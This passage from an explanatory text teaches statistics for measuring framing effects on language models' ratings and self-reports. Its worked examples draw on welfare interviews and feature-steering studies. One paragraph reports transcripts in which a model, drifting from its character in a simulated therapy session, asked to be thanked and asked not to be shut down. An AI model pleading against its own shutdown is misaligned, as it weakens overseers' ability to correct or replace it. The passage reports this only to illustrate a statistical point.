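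Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, showed that the square root of the divergence is a true metric, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The divergence itself lacks this property. If a model answers "yes" 0, 50 and 100 percent of the time under three framings, the divergence is 0.31 bits between consecutive framings but 1 bit between the first and third, more than the two steps combined. With square roots, the two steps are 0.56 each and add up to 1.12, more than the direct distance of 1. The square root is therefore better for mapping or grouping many framings, while the divergence is the one to report as information.

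### How much weight each framing gets

The JSD as described so far treats the two framings as equally likely, but they can also be given different weights. The midpoint then becomes a weighted average of the two distributions, and the two KL divergences are averaged with the same weights. Some analysts set the weights in proportion to the sample sizes. With 900 answers under A and 100 under B, the value for the contentment example falls from 0.049 to 0.018 bits, although neither distribution has changed. The maximum also falls, from 1 bit to 0.47, because an observer who knows that 90 percent of the answers came from A starts out less uncertain about which framing produced a given answer.

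Equal weights are usually the right choice for comparing framings, because the researcher, not the model, determines how many answers are collected under each framing. Sample-size weights are mainly useful for testing, where they make the JSD a multiple of the G statistic, a close relative of chi-square. Like TV, the JSD has a noise floor under either weighting, so *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (Zunino, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) compares its values against a baseline from shuffled data.

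The measure also extends to more than two framings, with the average of all of them replacing the midpoint. For A, B and C together it is 0.068 bits, and the maximum for three equally weighted framings is 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for two. Other extensions have different maximums. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses one based on the distribution with the smallest average JSD from all the others, which cannot exceed about 0.46 when there are two possible answers. A value of 0.4 is then close to complete inconsistency, though it would be modest on a scale from 0 to 1.

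## Wasserstein distance: how far ratings moved

In the contentment example, 20 percentage points moved one step down the scale in framing B and two steps in framing C. Total variation (TV) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) from A are the same for both framings, but most people who ask a model how content it is would consider the change in C bigger. The Wasserstein distance (W1) from A is exactly twice as large for C as for B.

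W1 is the smallest average distance, in scale steps, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also called earth mover's distance, because each distribution can be pictured as piles of earth along a line. To calculate W1, multiply each amount moved by the distance it moves, add the results, and find the smallest possible total. Turning A into B requires moving 0.20 of the probability one step, so W1 is 0.20 steps. Turning A into C requires moving the same amount two steps, so W1 is 0.40 steps.

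### Adding up the gaps

The cheapest plan is harder to spot when every share changes, but because ratings lie on a line, a simple sum gives its cost:

W1(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

F_P(k), the cumulative distribution, is the share of ratings at or below k under P. The sum runs over every rating except the highest, where both shares are 1.

| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
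| Framing A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Framing B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Framing C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Gap between A and B | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gap between A and C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The boundary between ratings 2 and 3 shows why this works. Under A, 40 percent of the ratings lie below it, and under B, 60 percent do, so any plan that turns A into B must move at least 0.20 of the probability across it. Each crossing is one step, so adding these minimum amounts over all the boundaries gives a total that no plan can go below. Matching the lowest ratings with the lowest and working upwards achieves this total, because it never moves probability across the same boundary in both directions.

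SciPy's *wasserstein_distance* function takes the ratings as values and their shares as weights. If an analyst passes in only the two lists of shares, the function treats the shares as the data. It then returns 0 for A and B, and also for A and C, because all three lists contain the same five numbers in different orders.

### Total variation and the length of the scale

On a scale with N ratings, probability that moves at all moves at least one step and at most N − 1. TV is the amount that has to move, so

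TV ≤ W1 ≤ (N − 1) × TV

With a TV of 0.20 on a five-point scale, W1 can be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. The shift from A to B has a W1 of 0.20. If a framing instead moved the 20 answers at rating 1 under A to rating 5, W1 would be 0.80. With only two options, W1 and TV are equal.

Dividing W1 by TV gives the average number of steps the moved probability travelled, which is 1 for B and 2 for C. This ratio is worth reporting because W1 alone does not distinguish many small moves from a few large ones. For example, W1 would also be 0.40 if 40 percent of the probability had moved one step.

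The use of W1 on language models' survey answers goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares nine models' option probabilities on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with the answers of Americans in general and of 60 demographic groups. It explains the choice of measure with a hypothetical question to which every person answers "A great deal". W1 puts a model that always answers "A fair amount" closer to the public than one that always answers "Not at all", while TV puts both at the same distance. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

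The questions had different numbers of options, so Santurkar and colleagues divided each W1 by its largest possible value, which is N − 1 for a question with N options, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. In the contentment example, the distances after division are 0.05 for B and 0.10 for C.

Similarity scores of this kind can overstate how well a model matches people's answers. A model that gives every option the same probability never scores below 0.5, whatever people answer, because the average option is at most half a scale away from any answer. This may partly explain why ada, a small base model, scored 0.822 against the answers of political moderates while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. The larger model tended to put almost all its probability on one view, which lowers the score a lot when people are divided.

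### What a difference in means leaves out

Many studies compare the average rating under two framings, and the difference between those averages can never exceed W1. Moving 0.10 of the probability up two steps raises the mean by 0.20, and moving it down two steps lowers the mean by the same amount. The change in the mean is therefore the total upward movement minus the total downward movement, while W1 is their sum.

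W1 equals the absolute difference in means when all the movement goes in one direction, as it does here. The mean rating is 2.7 under A, 2.5 under B and 2.3 under C, so the means differ by 0.20 between A and B and by 0.40 between A and C. W1 gives the same values, so it adds no information in this case.

W1 and the change in the mean differ most when answers split in opposite directions. If a model always answers 3 under one framing and splits its answers evenly between 1 and 5 under another, the mean stays at 3, but W1 is 2 because half the probability moved down two steps and the other half moved up two. TV and JSD are both at their maximum of 1, as they would be if every answer had moved from 3 to 4.

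Like TV, W1 has no sign, so it's best to report it with the signed change in the mean. The upward movement is then (W1 + change) / 2, and the downward movement is (W1 − change) / 2. For the split, both equal one step.

Language models do produce ratings that cancel in this way. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had three small open models rate their agreement with statements that the context could not settle, such as whether David is the scientist when Sandra and David both work in the biology building. The average bias was close to zero for all three models, but many ratings agreed strongly with the stereotype and about as many went strongly against it. The models also used the midpoint less than people tend to. Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore added a polarisation index, which gives the share of ratings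 that lean far towards the stereotype. W1 can measure something similar without a cut-off. The W1 distance between the observed ratings and a hypothetical set with every rating at the midpoint is the average distance of the observed ratings from the midpoint.

Cancellation can also happen between questions. If a framing moves every answer from 3 to 5 on one question and from 5 to 3 on another, the ratings pooled over both questions do not change. W1 is therefore 0 on the pooled ratings, but 2 when computed for each question and then averaged.

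### Leading interviewers and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model and the tests run on it, applies a difference in means to self-reports. Before the release in June, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, interview Mythos 5 about its own situation. The interviews started from 41 questions, on subjects such as consciousness, deprecation and the ability to end conversations. The interviewer used each question in about 40 interviews, varying its style, persona and follow-up questions. When a question concerned something potentially negative, Mythos 5 also rated its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 4.51.

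Anthropic then ran two more sets of interviews, telling the interviewer to lead the model in a positive direction in one and a negative direction in the other. The average ratings differed by 0.85 between the two sets. Anthropic calls the model moderately robust, and substantially more robust than its models from before Claude Opus 4.5.

A gap of 0.85 is about 14 percent of the scale's six steps. In the ordinary interviews, Mythos 5 rated its situation only 0.13 higher than Opus 4.8 did, so the direction the interviewer leaned made over six times as much difference as the choice between those two models.

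Since a difference in means can't exceed W1, the ratings moved by at least 0.85 steps. How much further they moved, and in what pattern, depends on the full distributions. Here are three invented possibilities, assuming for simplicity that every rating is 4 when the interviewer leads negatively:

| Ratings when the interviewer leads positively | Mean gap | W1 | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% at 4, 85% at 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
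| 65% at 4, 10% at 5, 25% at 7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 25% at 2, 30% at 4, 45% at 7 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 0.70 |

The same mean gap can come from three different patterns, and a welfare researcher would respond differently to each. A model that usually adds one step to its rating has a mild tendency to go along with its interviewer. If most ratings stay the same and a quarter jump to 7, most interviews are unaffected but a few are badly distorted. If a quarter of the ratings fall to 2 when the interviewer is encouraging, some answers move against the lead, so "susceptible to leading questions" no longer describes the model adequately.

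The average over questions also doesn't show how much the shift varies from question to question. A gap of 0.85 could be 1.7 steps on half the questions and none on the rest. Nor does the average show where the ordinary interviews lie between the two leading sets. The whole gap could come from negative interviewers lowering the ratings while positive ones had no effect.

W1 would stay small if ratings fell sharply in only a few interviews. In the same card, Anthropic describes three transcripts in which Mythos 5 drifted from its usual character during a simulated therapy session. In one it complained of ingratitude and asked to be thanked, and in another it asked not to be shut down. When Anthropic added the interview questions to the end of these conversations, the model rated its situation lower than in the ordinary interviews. Anthropic chose the three as illustrations, so they don't show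 how often this happens, and it found little character drift overall. If one interview in a hundred went this way and its rating fell from 5 to 1, with the others unchanged, the mean would fall by 0.04 and W1 would also be 0.04. As with rare claims of suffering, the rate itself is more useful. Here that could be the share of ratings at 1 or 2, which is already calculated as part of W1.

### Claims instead of ratings

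Anthropic uses a separate measure to compare what models say in the interviews. It extracts the distinct claims from each interview and records each claim's expression rate, the fraction of interviews in which the model makes it. The distance between two models is the average absolute difference in these rates over all claims. For example, Mythos 5 claimed that AI systems deserve some legal protection in every relevant answer, while the earlier Mythos Preview did so in 49 percent, a difference of 0.51.

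In any one interview, a model either makes a claim or doesn't. With two possible outcomes, the TV is the absolute difference in rates, so Anthropic's measure is the average TV across claims. It needs no rating scale and picks up changes that ratings miss. About 20 percent of the summarised opinions of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 raised the concern that training had shaped the model's self-reports, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. A model could start adding that caveat to every answer without changing any of its ratings.

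The measure's weakness is that it depends on which claims are listed. Mythos 5 repeated some hedges in 99 percent of its responses, and most of its hedges were also common in other models. Every claim that both models nearly always make pulls the average towards zero. If one claim differs by 0.51 and nineteen others don't differ at all, the distance is about 0.03. Splitting a claim on which the models differ into several similar ones raises the average. The individual claims with the largest differences are therefore more informative than the average.

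The system card uses this measure to compare models, but not to compare the two kinds of leading interviewer. The measure would work for both, and the second comparison would show whether a leading interviewer changes what the model claims or only the number it gives.

Anthropic kept reporting the mean gap in later cards. It was 0.58 for Claude Opus 5 in July, statistically tied with 0.57 for Opus 4.8, and 0.69 for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Both cards keep the 41 questions and the seven-point scale but reduce the interviews to about 25 per question. They also describe grouping similar claims across models before comparing rates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the findings of the welfare assessment in the Mythos 5.2 card in November, but this comment does not address the assessment's method.

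The September card lists 0.69 next to June's 0.85, but the September interviewer was Claude Opus 4.7. If Anthropic carried the June figure over unchanged, some of the apparent improvement could come from the change of interviewer. Anyone could compute W1 if Anthropic published the number of ratings at each point of the scale, for each question and each kind of interviewer. This would add only fourteen counts per question.

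### Are the steps equally wide?

W1 treats every step as equally wide, which may not be true of a model's ratings. On Anthropic's scale, going from 4 to 5 turns a neutral answer into a positive one, while going from 6 to 7 only makes a positive answer stronger. An analyst could reasonably give the first step more weight. Comparing means also assumes that the steps are equal.

The cumulative gaps can be used to check how much the assumption of equal steps matters. If the steps are unequal, each gap is multiplied by the width of its step before the gaps are added up. A and B have a gap only at the boundary between ratings 2 and 3. A and C have the same gap there and another between ratings 1 and 2, so C is further from A than B is, however wide the steps are.

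Other rankings depend on the spacing between ratings. Suppose framing D moves 30 percentage points of the ratings from 3 to 4. Its W1 from A is 0.30, less than C's 0.40. If the step from 3 to 4 were twice as wide as the others, D's distance would be 0.60 and the order would reverse. A ranking holds for every spacing only if each cumulative gap in one comparison is at least as large as the corresponding gap in the other. Otherwise, the analyst has to defend the spacing or say that the ranking depends on it. The gaps themselves are still meaningful, because a result such as "the share of ratings at 2 or lower rose by 20 percentage points" doesn't depend on how wide the steps are.

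Dividing by N − 1 doesn't make different scales interchangeable either. Merzlyakova and colleagues tried scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points and found that the number of points affected the distribution of responses more than whether high numbers meant agreement or disagreement. Two-point scales gave substantially different results from all the others.

### Answers that are not on the scale

A refusal has no position on a rating scale, so its distance from a 3 is undefined. Santurkar and colleagues left the "Refused" option out of W1 and compared refusal rates separately. When the last option was a hedge such as "About the same", they gave it the average of the other options' positions. That makes sense for a question about whether something is getting better or worse, because "about the same" lies between those answers, unlike a statement of uncertainty.

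Leaving refusals out can hide a shift or create one. Suppose a model rates its contentment 2 half the time and 4 half the time. Under a new framing, it refuses whenever it would have answered 2 and otherwise answers 4. Among the remaining ratings, the mean rises from 3 to 4 and W1 is 1, although no answer moved up the scale. Reporting W1 alone would suggest that the model became more content. Reporting "W1 of 1 step among ratings, refusals up from 0 to 50 percent" gives readers a chance to notice that the refusals could explain the shift.

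W1 in this example depends heavily on the rating assigned to refusals. It would be 0 if they all counted as 2, and 1.5 if they all counted as 5. It is doubtful that a refusal stands for a hidden rating at all, so this range is more useful as a warning about that dependence than as an estimate of W1.

### One rule or a blend

W1 is appropriate when the answers have an order, and JSD when they don't, but many questionnaires contain both kinds of question. Santurkar and colleagues treated all their survey questions as ordered, but Merzlyakova and colleagues judge that only about 40 percent of the answer sets have a clear order. The others have at best a weak order, and some are plain categories. Numbering the options of an unordered question from 1 to 4 creates meaningless distances, and listing the options in a different order would change W1.

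In August 2026, Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore averaged two measures for their own comparison of models with survey respondents. The first is W1 divided by its maximum, and the second is the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence. The average lets them use one measure for all 158 questions without sorting them into ordered and unordered ones.

On a question that does have an order, though, the composite blurs what W1 was chosen to show. For the contentment example, with logarithms in base 2, it comes out like this:

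| Comparison | W1 / 4 | Jensen–Shannon distance | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.221 | 0.136 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 0.221 | 0.161 |

C is twice as far from A as B is by W1, but only 18 percent further by the composite. Taking the square root makes small divergences larger, so the Jensen–Shannon half, which ignores order, dominates the composite. The equal weights are a convention, and different weights would give a different ratio. The composite value of 0.161 also isn't a number of steps, a share of probability or an amount of information. The Jensen–Shannon half counts refusals as an answer, while the W1 half leaves them out, following the method of Santurkar and colleagues.

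The most useful findings of the August study are visible only when the two halves of the composite are looked at separately instead of averaged. Changing the order of the answers or the number of points on the scale mainly affected the W1 half, that is, where on the scale the probability lay. For two of the three models, the Jensen–Shannon distance was similar whether the model chose from a list or answered freely.

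It is better to decide before collecting data which questions have ordered answer options, then report W1 for those and JSD for the others, without averaging across the two groups. If it is doubtful whether a question's options have an order, researchers can report both measures. This is easier in self-report studies than in opinion surveys, because self-report researchers usually write the questions themselves and can make the order of a rating scale explicit.

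## The chi-square test: whether anything changed

Total variation (TV), the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and the Wasserstein distance (W1) all measure the size of a shift. But a researcher who reports a TV of 0.20 should arguably first test whether the framing changed the answers at all, by checking whether chance alone would often produce a TV that large. For answers in categories, the usual way to do this is the chi-square test, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1900.

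### From counts to a p-value

The test starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that both framings have the same answer distribution. If so, pooling all the answers gives the best estimate of that distribution. In the contentment example, framings A and B together produced 60 ratings of 3 in 200 answers, or 30 percent, so each framing should have produced about 30 of them, which is called the expected count.

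| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Framing B | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected for each | 20 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Contribution to chi-square | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 0 | 13.33 |

The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E), each divided by the expected count:

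χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum runs over all ten cells, five for each framing. We divide by E because large counts vary more by chance than small ones.

The chi-square values that chance produces tend to be larger when there are more degrees of freedom. Describing two separate distributions over five ratings takes eight probabilities, since the fifth in each follows from the other four. Describing one shared distribution takes four, so the test has 8 − 4 = 4 degrees of freedom. With 4 degrees of freedom and only chance at work, chi-square averages 4 and exceeds 9.49 only 5 percent of the time.

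The value for A and B is 13.33. If nothing had changed, a value at least that large would turn up in about 1 percent of experiments, so the p-value is 0.01. Many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Comparing A with C gives the same value and p-value, because the test ignores the order of the ratings. The probability that nothing changed also depends on how plausible a change was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that this probability is 1 percent.

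### Why a p-value is not a size

Suppose the researcher had collected 20 answers per framing, or 1,000, and had found the same shares.

| Answers per framing | Chi-square | p-value | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.67 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 13.33 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 133.3 | about 10⁻²⁷ | 0.26 |

The measured shift is identical in all three rows. Only the amount of evidence differs, because chi-square grows in proportion to the number of answers when the shares stay fixed. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, an analysis of statistics for two-by-two tables, rejects chi-square as an effect size for this reason. Dividing it by the total number of answers, N, and taking the square root gives Cramér's V, which does measure size:

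V = √(χ² / N)

This formula holds for any comparison of two framings, and V runs from 0 to 1. (In tables with more rows, the divisor is N times k, where k is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.)

In real studies, a smaller p-value can come with a smaller effect. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tests whether the language of a question is associated with the institutional framework in a chatbot's answer. With all prompts pooled, the p-value is about 10⁻²⁶⁸ and V is 0.70. For the prompts that forced a single answer, the p-value is larger, at about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but V is also higher, at 0.88. The pooled test has the smaller p-value because it includes three times as many answers. Because these calculations treat all responses as independent, the paper reports them only as descriptive evidence.

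A V of 0.26 would usually count as small. *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics*, a study of community pharmacies, gives the conventional thresholds for comparing two groups as 0.10 for a small effect, 0.30 for medium and 0.50 for large. It treats them as rough benchmarks, to be read alongside the answers. That caution matters even more for self-reports, because there is little basis for saying what a normal shift is.

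A language model will almost never compute exactly the same probabilities for two differently worded prompts, so "did anything change?" may not be the right first question. The null hypothesis is almost always false before anyone draws a sample, and the test will reject it if the sample is large enough. A small p-value then mostly shows that the researcher collected enough answers to detect the change. The test is still useful as a guard against mistaking chance for a shift, but the size of the shift needs a separate measure.

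### Almost the same quantity as JSD

A close relative of chi-square, the G statistic, uses logarithms in place of squared gaps:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

G compares how probable the observed counts are when each framing has its own distribution with how probable they are when both share one. Li, in *DNA Segmentation as A Model Selection Process*, uses this comparison to find places where the composition of a DNA sequence changes, and notes that G equals twice the number of observations times the JSD in nats:

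G = 2N × JSD

Li weights the two parts of the sequence by their lengths, so the result is the ordinary JSD when both framings have the same number of answers. For A and B, 2 × 200 × 0.0340 gives 13.59 (p = 0.009), close to the chi-square of 13.33.

Li's count of degrees of freedom shouldn't be carried over here. Li uses 4 for DNA's four letters because the method also estimates the position of the split from the data. A comparison of two framings has no split to estimate, so four possible answers give 3 degrees of freedom.

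The relation extends to more than two framings. Osán, Bussandri and Lamberti (2017), in *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence*, give a version for JSD in bits, which adds a factor of 0.693. Their degrees of freedom are the number of answers minus one, times the number of sources (here, framings) minus one. For framings A, B and C together, the JSD of 0.068 bits gives a G of 28.3 on 8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.0004.

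Cramér's V is just as closely tied to JSD. When the two samples are the same size, the JSD in bits lies between 0.72V² and V². V therefore shares JSD's sensitivity to rare answers. It is 0.02 when "yes" answers rise from 50 to 52 percent, but 0.10 when they rise from 0 to 2 percent. Because V and JSD give nearly the same information about a table, reporting TV with either one is more informative than reporting both.

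### Claims of consciousness under steering

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) describe an experiment that gives a real two-by-two table. They told Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to keep its attention on its own focusing. Then they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and requested an honest, direct answer.

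Berg and colleagues kept the wording the same in both conditions and changed the model's internal activity by a method known as steering. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into more interpretable features, had identified features related to deception and roleplay. In each trial, the researchers chose two to four of these features at random and either suppressed or amplified them while the model wrote. The same statistics apply, although steering isn't a framing in the usual sense.

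The model claimed to be conscious in 48 of 50 trials (96 percent) with the features suppressed and in 8 of 50 (16 percent) with them amplified.

| Condition | Claims consciousness | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Features suppressed | 48 | 2 |
| Features amplified | 8 | 42 |
| Expected for each | 28 | 22 |

Berg and colleagues report a z of 8.06 and a p-value of 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. A z-value is a difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in that difference. The counts give a difference of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.0993 under the null hypothesis, so they reproduce the reported z of 8.06. In a two-by-two table, chi-square is the square of z. Every cell here is 20 away from its expected count, and the four cells' contributions to chi-square add up to 64.9.

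The other measures also indicate a very large shift, with TV at 0.80, V at 0.81 and the JSD at 0.55 bits. G is 76.4, noticeably higher than chi-square, because the two statistics agree closely only when the shift is small. Chance is not a serious explanation for the change in the claims' frequency, though their meaning is disputed.

Berg and colleagues also applied the steering after three control prompts: one about Roman history, one about consciousness as a concept, and one with no preparation. The model made no claims of experience after any of them, in either condition. Chi-square can't be computed here because the formula divides by the expected number of claims, which is zero. One can report only the zero counts and the number of trials.

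### When counts are small

The p-value of a chi-square test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are low. A common rule, which *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics* follows, is that no expected count should be below 1 and at most a fifth should be below 5. The contentment example with 20 answers per framing breaks this rule, because three of the five expected counts in each framing (4, 6, 6, 2 and 2) are below 5.

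The rule concerns expected counts, not observed ones, so a table can satisfy it even if one cell is zero. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* merges categories whenever a family of models has no answers in one of them, comparing option B with everything else. Claude models chose A 210 times, B 0 times and neither 70 times under one version of the question, and 0, 200 and 80 times under the other. The expected counts are 105, 100 and 75, so the full table satisfied the rule. Merging A with the noncompliant answers (neither A nor B) lowers Cramér's V from 0.86 to 0.75. Merging made sense for Mistral's models, which produced only one noncompliant answer in 120.

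When the rule fails, a permutation test is a good replacement. It works as follows.

1. Compute chi-square, or any other measure of the shift, for the real data.
2. Pool the answers and reassign the framing labels at random, keeping the number of answers per framing the same.
3. Compute the measure again, and repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the measure is at least as large as in the real data.

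If the framing made no difference, the labels are arbitrary and the real data should look like a typical shuffle. For small samples, a program can try every possible assignment of labels instead of a random selection. With 20 answers per framing, this gives an exact p-value of 0.70 for A and B, compared with 0.62 from the approximation. The approximate p-value can also be too high. Šekrst's plain "Are you conscious?" and the version requiring one word without hedging, with 25 answers each, have a chi-square of 7.14 on 2 degrees of freedom. The approximate p-value is 0.028 and the exact one is 0.018, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

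Fisher's exact test applies the same idea to two-by-two tables and is useful when samples are small. Besides steering several features together, Berg and colleagues varied six features one at a time, with ten runs at each strength, and reported the data on their project page. For a feature labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty", the model claimed consciousness in 6 of 10 runs at the strongest suppression and 1 of 10 at the strongest amplification. Chi-square gives a p-value of 0.019. Fisher's test holds the total at seven claims and calculates how often a random split of the 20 runs into two groups of ten would be at least this uneven. This gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's test is somewhat cautious in small samples, so the appropriate p-value may lie between the two, but with only ten runs per condition, the choice of test determines whether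 the result passes the threshold.

The result also depends on which categories go into the test. For the rainforest sentence in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's conformity experiment, GPT-6 Sol's share of "necessary" stayed at zero while its other choices shifted. A Fisher test on that word alone can't detect this shift, because the share was zero in both conditions. But they also ran permutation tests on the chi-square of all four options, with 20,000 shuffles each, and got p-values below 0.05 for all three questions in which ten participants chose "necessary".

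### When there are many questions

At a threshold of 0.05, the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If a researcher tested 41 independent questions, the number in Anthropic's welfare interviews, and no answer distribution had changed, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 88 percent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compares the moods that four models express about headlines. For one type of headline, a test across all four models gives a chi-square of 663, with a V of 0.30. That result doesn't show which models differ, so the study then tests all six pairs against a threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The p-value of 0.0098 for framings A and B would narrowly miss that threshold.

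The Holm correction gives the same protection against even one false alarm and misses fewer real shifts. With ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results below 5 percent. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/10, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant.

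Suppose ten self-report questions have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.045, 0.21, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Without correction, six are significant. Bonferroni and Holm keep two, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini–Hochberg seems better for screening many questions to decide which deserve a larger sample, since a false alarm only leads to some extra queries. A published claim that one particular self-report changed needs the stricter Holm correction.

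Rajasekaran and Vasileiou applied the Holm correction to their Fisher tests but not to their permutation tests. When one participant chose "decayed" for the sentence about a bridge, Claude Sonnet 5.5's share of that word fell from 24 to 8 percent. This drop was significant in the permutation test but not in the corrected Fisher test. With 1,584 uncorrected comparisons, up to about 79 could have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone, so a single significant result from the permutation tests is weak evidence.

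### Does using the order help?

The chi-square test ignores the order of the ratings. The simplest test that uses the order is a trend test, which scores the ratings from 1 to 5 and divides the difference between the two means by its standard error. The trend test is better than chi-square at detecting shifts of some shapes, but not others.

The table adds a comparison with a steady drift. Under the first framing, each of the five ratings gets 20 percent of the answers. Under the second, the shares are 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26 percent.

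| Comparison | Answers per framing | Chi-square (p) | Trend z (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 13.33 (0.01) | 1.18 (0.24) |
| A and C | 100 | 13.33 (0.01) | 2.20 (0.03) |
| Steady drift | 100 | 2.29 (0.68) | 1.51 (0.13) |
| Steady drift | 200 | 4.59 (0.33) | 2.13 (0.03) |

The trend test doesn't detect the shift from A to B at all. It does better when comparing A with C, where the answers moved further, but still gives weaker evidence than chi-square. The trend test is better than chi-square at detecting the steady drift, and is the only one of the two that detects it with 200 answers per framing.

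This is because the square of the trend z is the part of chi-square due to a straight-line change across the scale. From A to B, that part is only 1.4 out of 13.33, because the framing only moved answers between two neighbouring ratings. In the steady drift, it is nearly all of the 2.29. The trend test has 1 degree of freedom, so its squared z only has to exceed 3.84, whereas chi-square has to exceed 9.49. But the trend test detects only straight-line change. If every answer of 3 split evenly into 1s and 5s, the trend z would be 0.

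A trend test also works when the conditions, rather than the answers, are ordered. Berg and colleagues set each feature to 13 strengths, from −0.6 to +0.6. For "Acts of deception and dishonesty", comparing the ten runs at each extreme gave a borderline result. A trend test on all 130 runs gives much stronger evidence, with a z of −4.6 and a p-value of about 0.000005, because it also uses the runs at intermediate strengths.

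An analyst should choose between the chi-square test and the trend test before seeing the data, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value doubles or nearly doubles the chance of a false alarm. The trend test suits a framing that is likely to push ratings steadily up or down, as a leading interviewer might. If nobody knows what the framing will do, chi-square is safer. A permutation test based on W1 is a reasonable compromise, because W1 accounts for the order of the ratings and opposite movements don't cancel.

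### When a test finds nothing

A p-value of 0.62 with 20 answers per framing does not show that the self-report is stable, since the same shift is significant with 100 answers. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence of no difference.

In an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance how large a shift would matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true shift is at least that large. Rejecting it supports the conclusion that any shift is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, two one-sided tests, which must rule out changes at or above an upper margin and at or below a lower one. In practice, the researcher checks whether a 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between the margins.

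In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, the DeepSeek models chose option B in 15 of 60 trials under one version of the question and 21 of 60 under the other, a rise of 10 percentage points with a p-value of 0.23. The paper calls DeepSeek its clearest case of low sensitivity, which is fair compared with an average rise of 64.5 points. But if the trials are independent, the 90 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 24, so a researcher who had set the margin at 10 points could not call these models stable.

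A shift can also be both statistically significant and negligible. If "yes" rises from 50 to 51 percent with 40,000 answers per framing, the p-value is 0.005, but the 90 percent interval for the increase is 0.4 to 1.6 points. With a margin of 5 points, we should conclude that the framing changed the answers, but by too little to matter.

With more than two answers, the margin can be a value of TV. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023) developed a test for this case in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*. They state the margin as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so a TV margin of 0.10 becomes 0.20. If the observed distance is below the margin, the method finds the best-fitting pair of distributions whose distance equals the margin, then simulates many pairs of samples from that pair. The answer distributions count as equivalent at the 5 percent level if the observed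 distance is smaller than at least 95 percent of the simulated distances.

Simulation is slower than a formula based on the normal distribution, but *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) warns that, for a related family of distances, tests based on such a formula can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. The method of Bastian and colleagues has the opposite, safer error. It declares equivalence slightly too rarely when some answers have exactly the same probability under both framings, as ratings 1, 4 and 5 do in framings A and B.

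## How much difference chance alone produces

Suppose a researcher asks the contentment question 100 times under framing A, then 100 more times under the same framing. If the shares in the example are the model's true probabilities, the two sets of counts will match exactly in about one of every 20,000 attempts. In nearly all the others, total variation (TV), the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and the Wasserstein distance (W1) will all be positive, even though nothing has changed. A TV of 0.20 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor, the distance that chance alone would produce.

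### The floor for each measure

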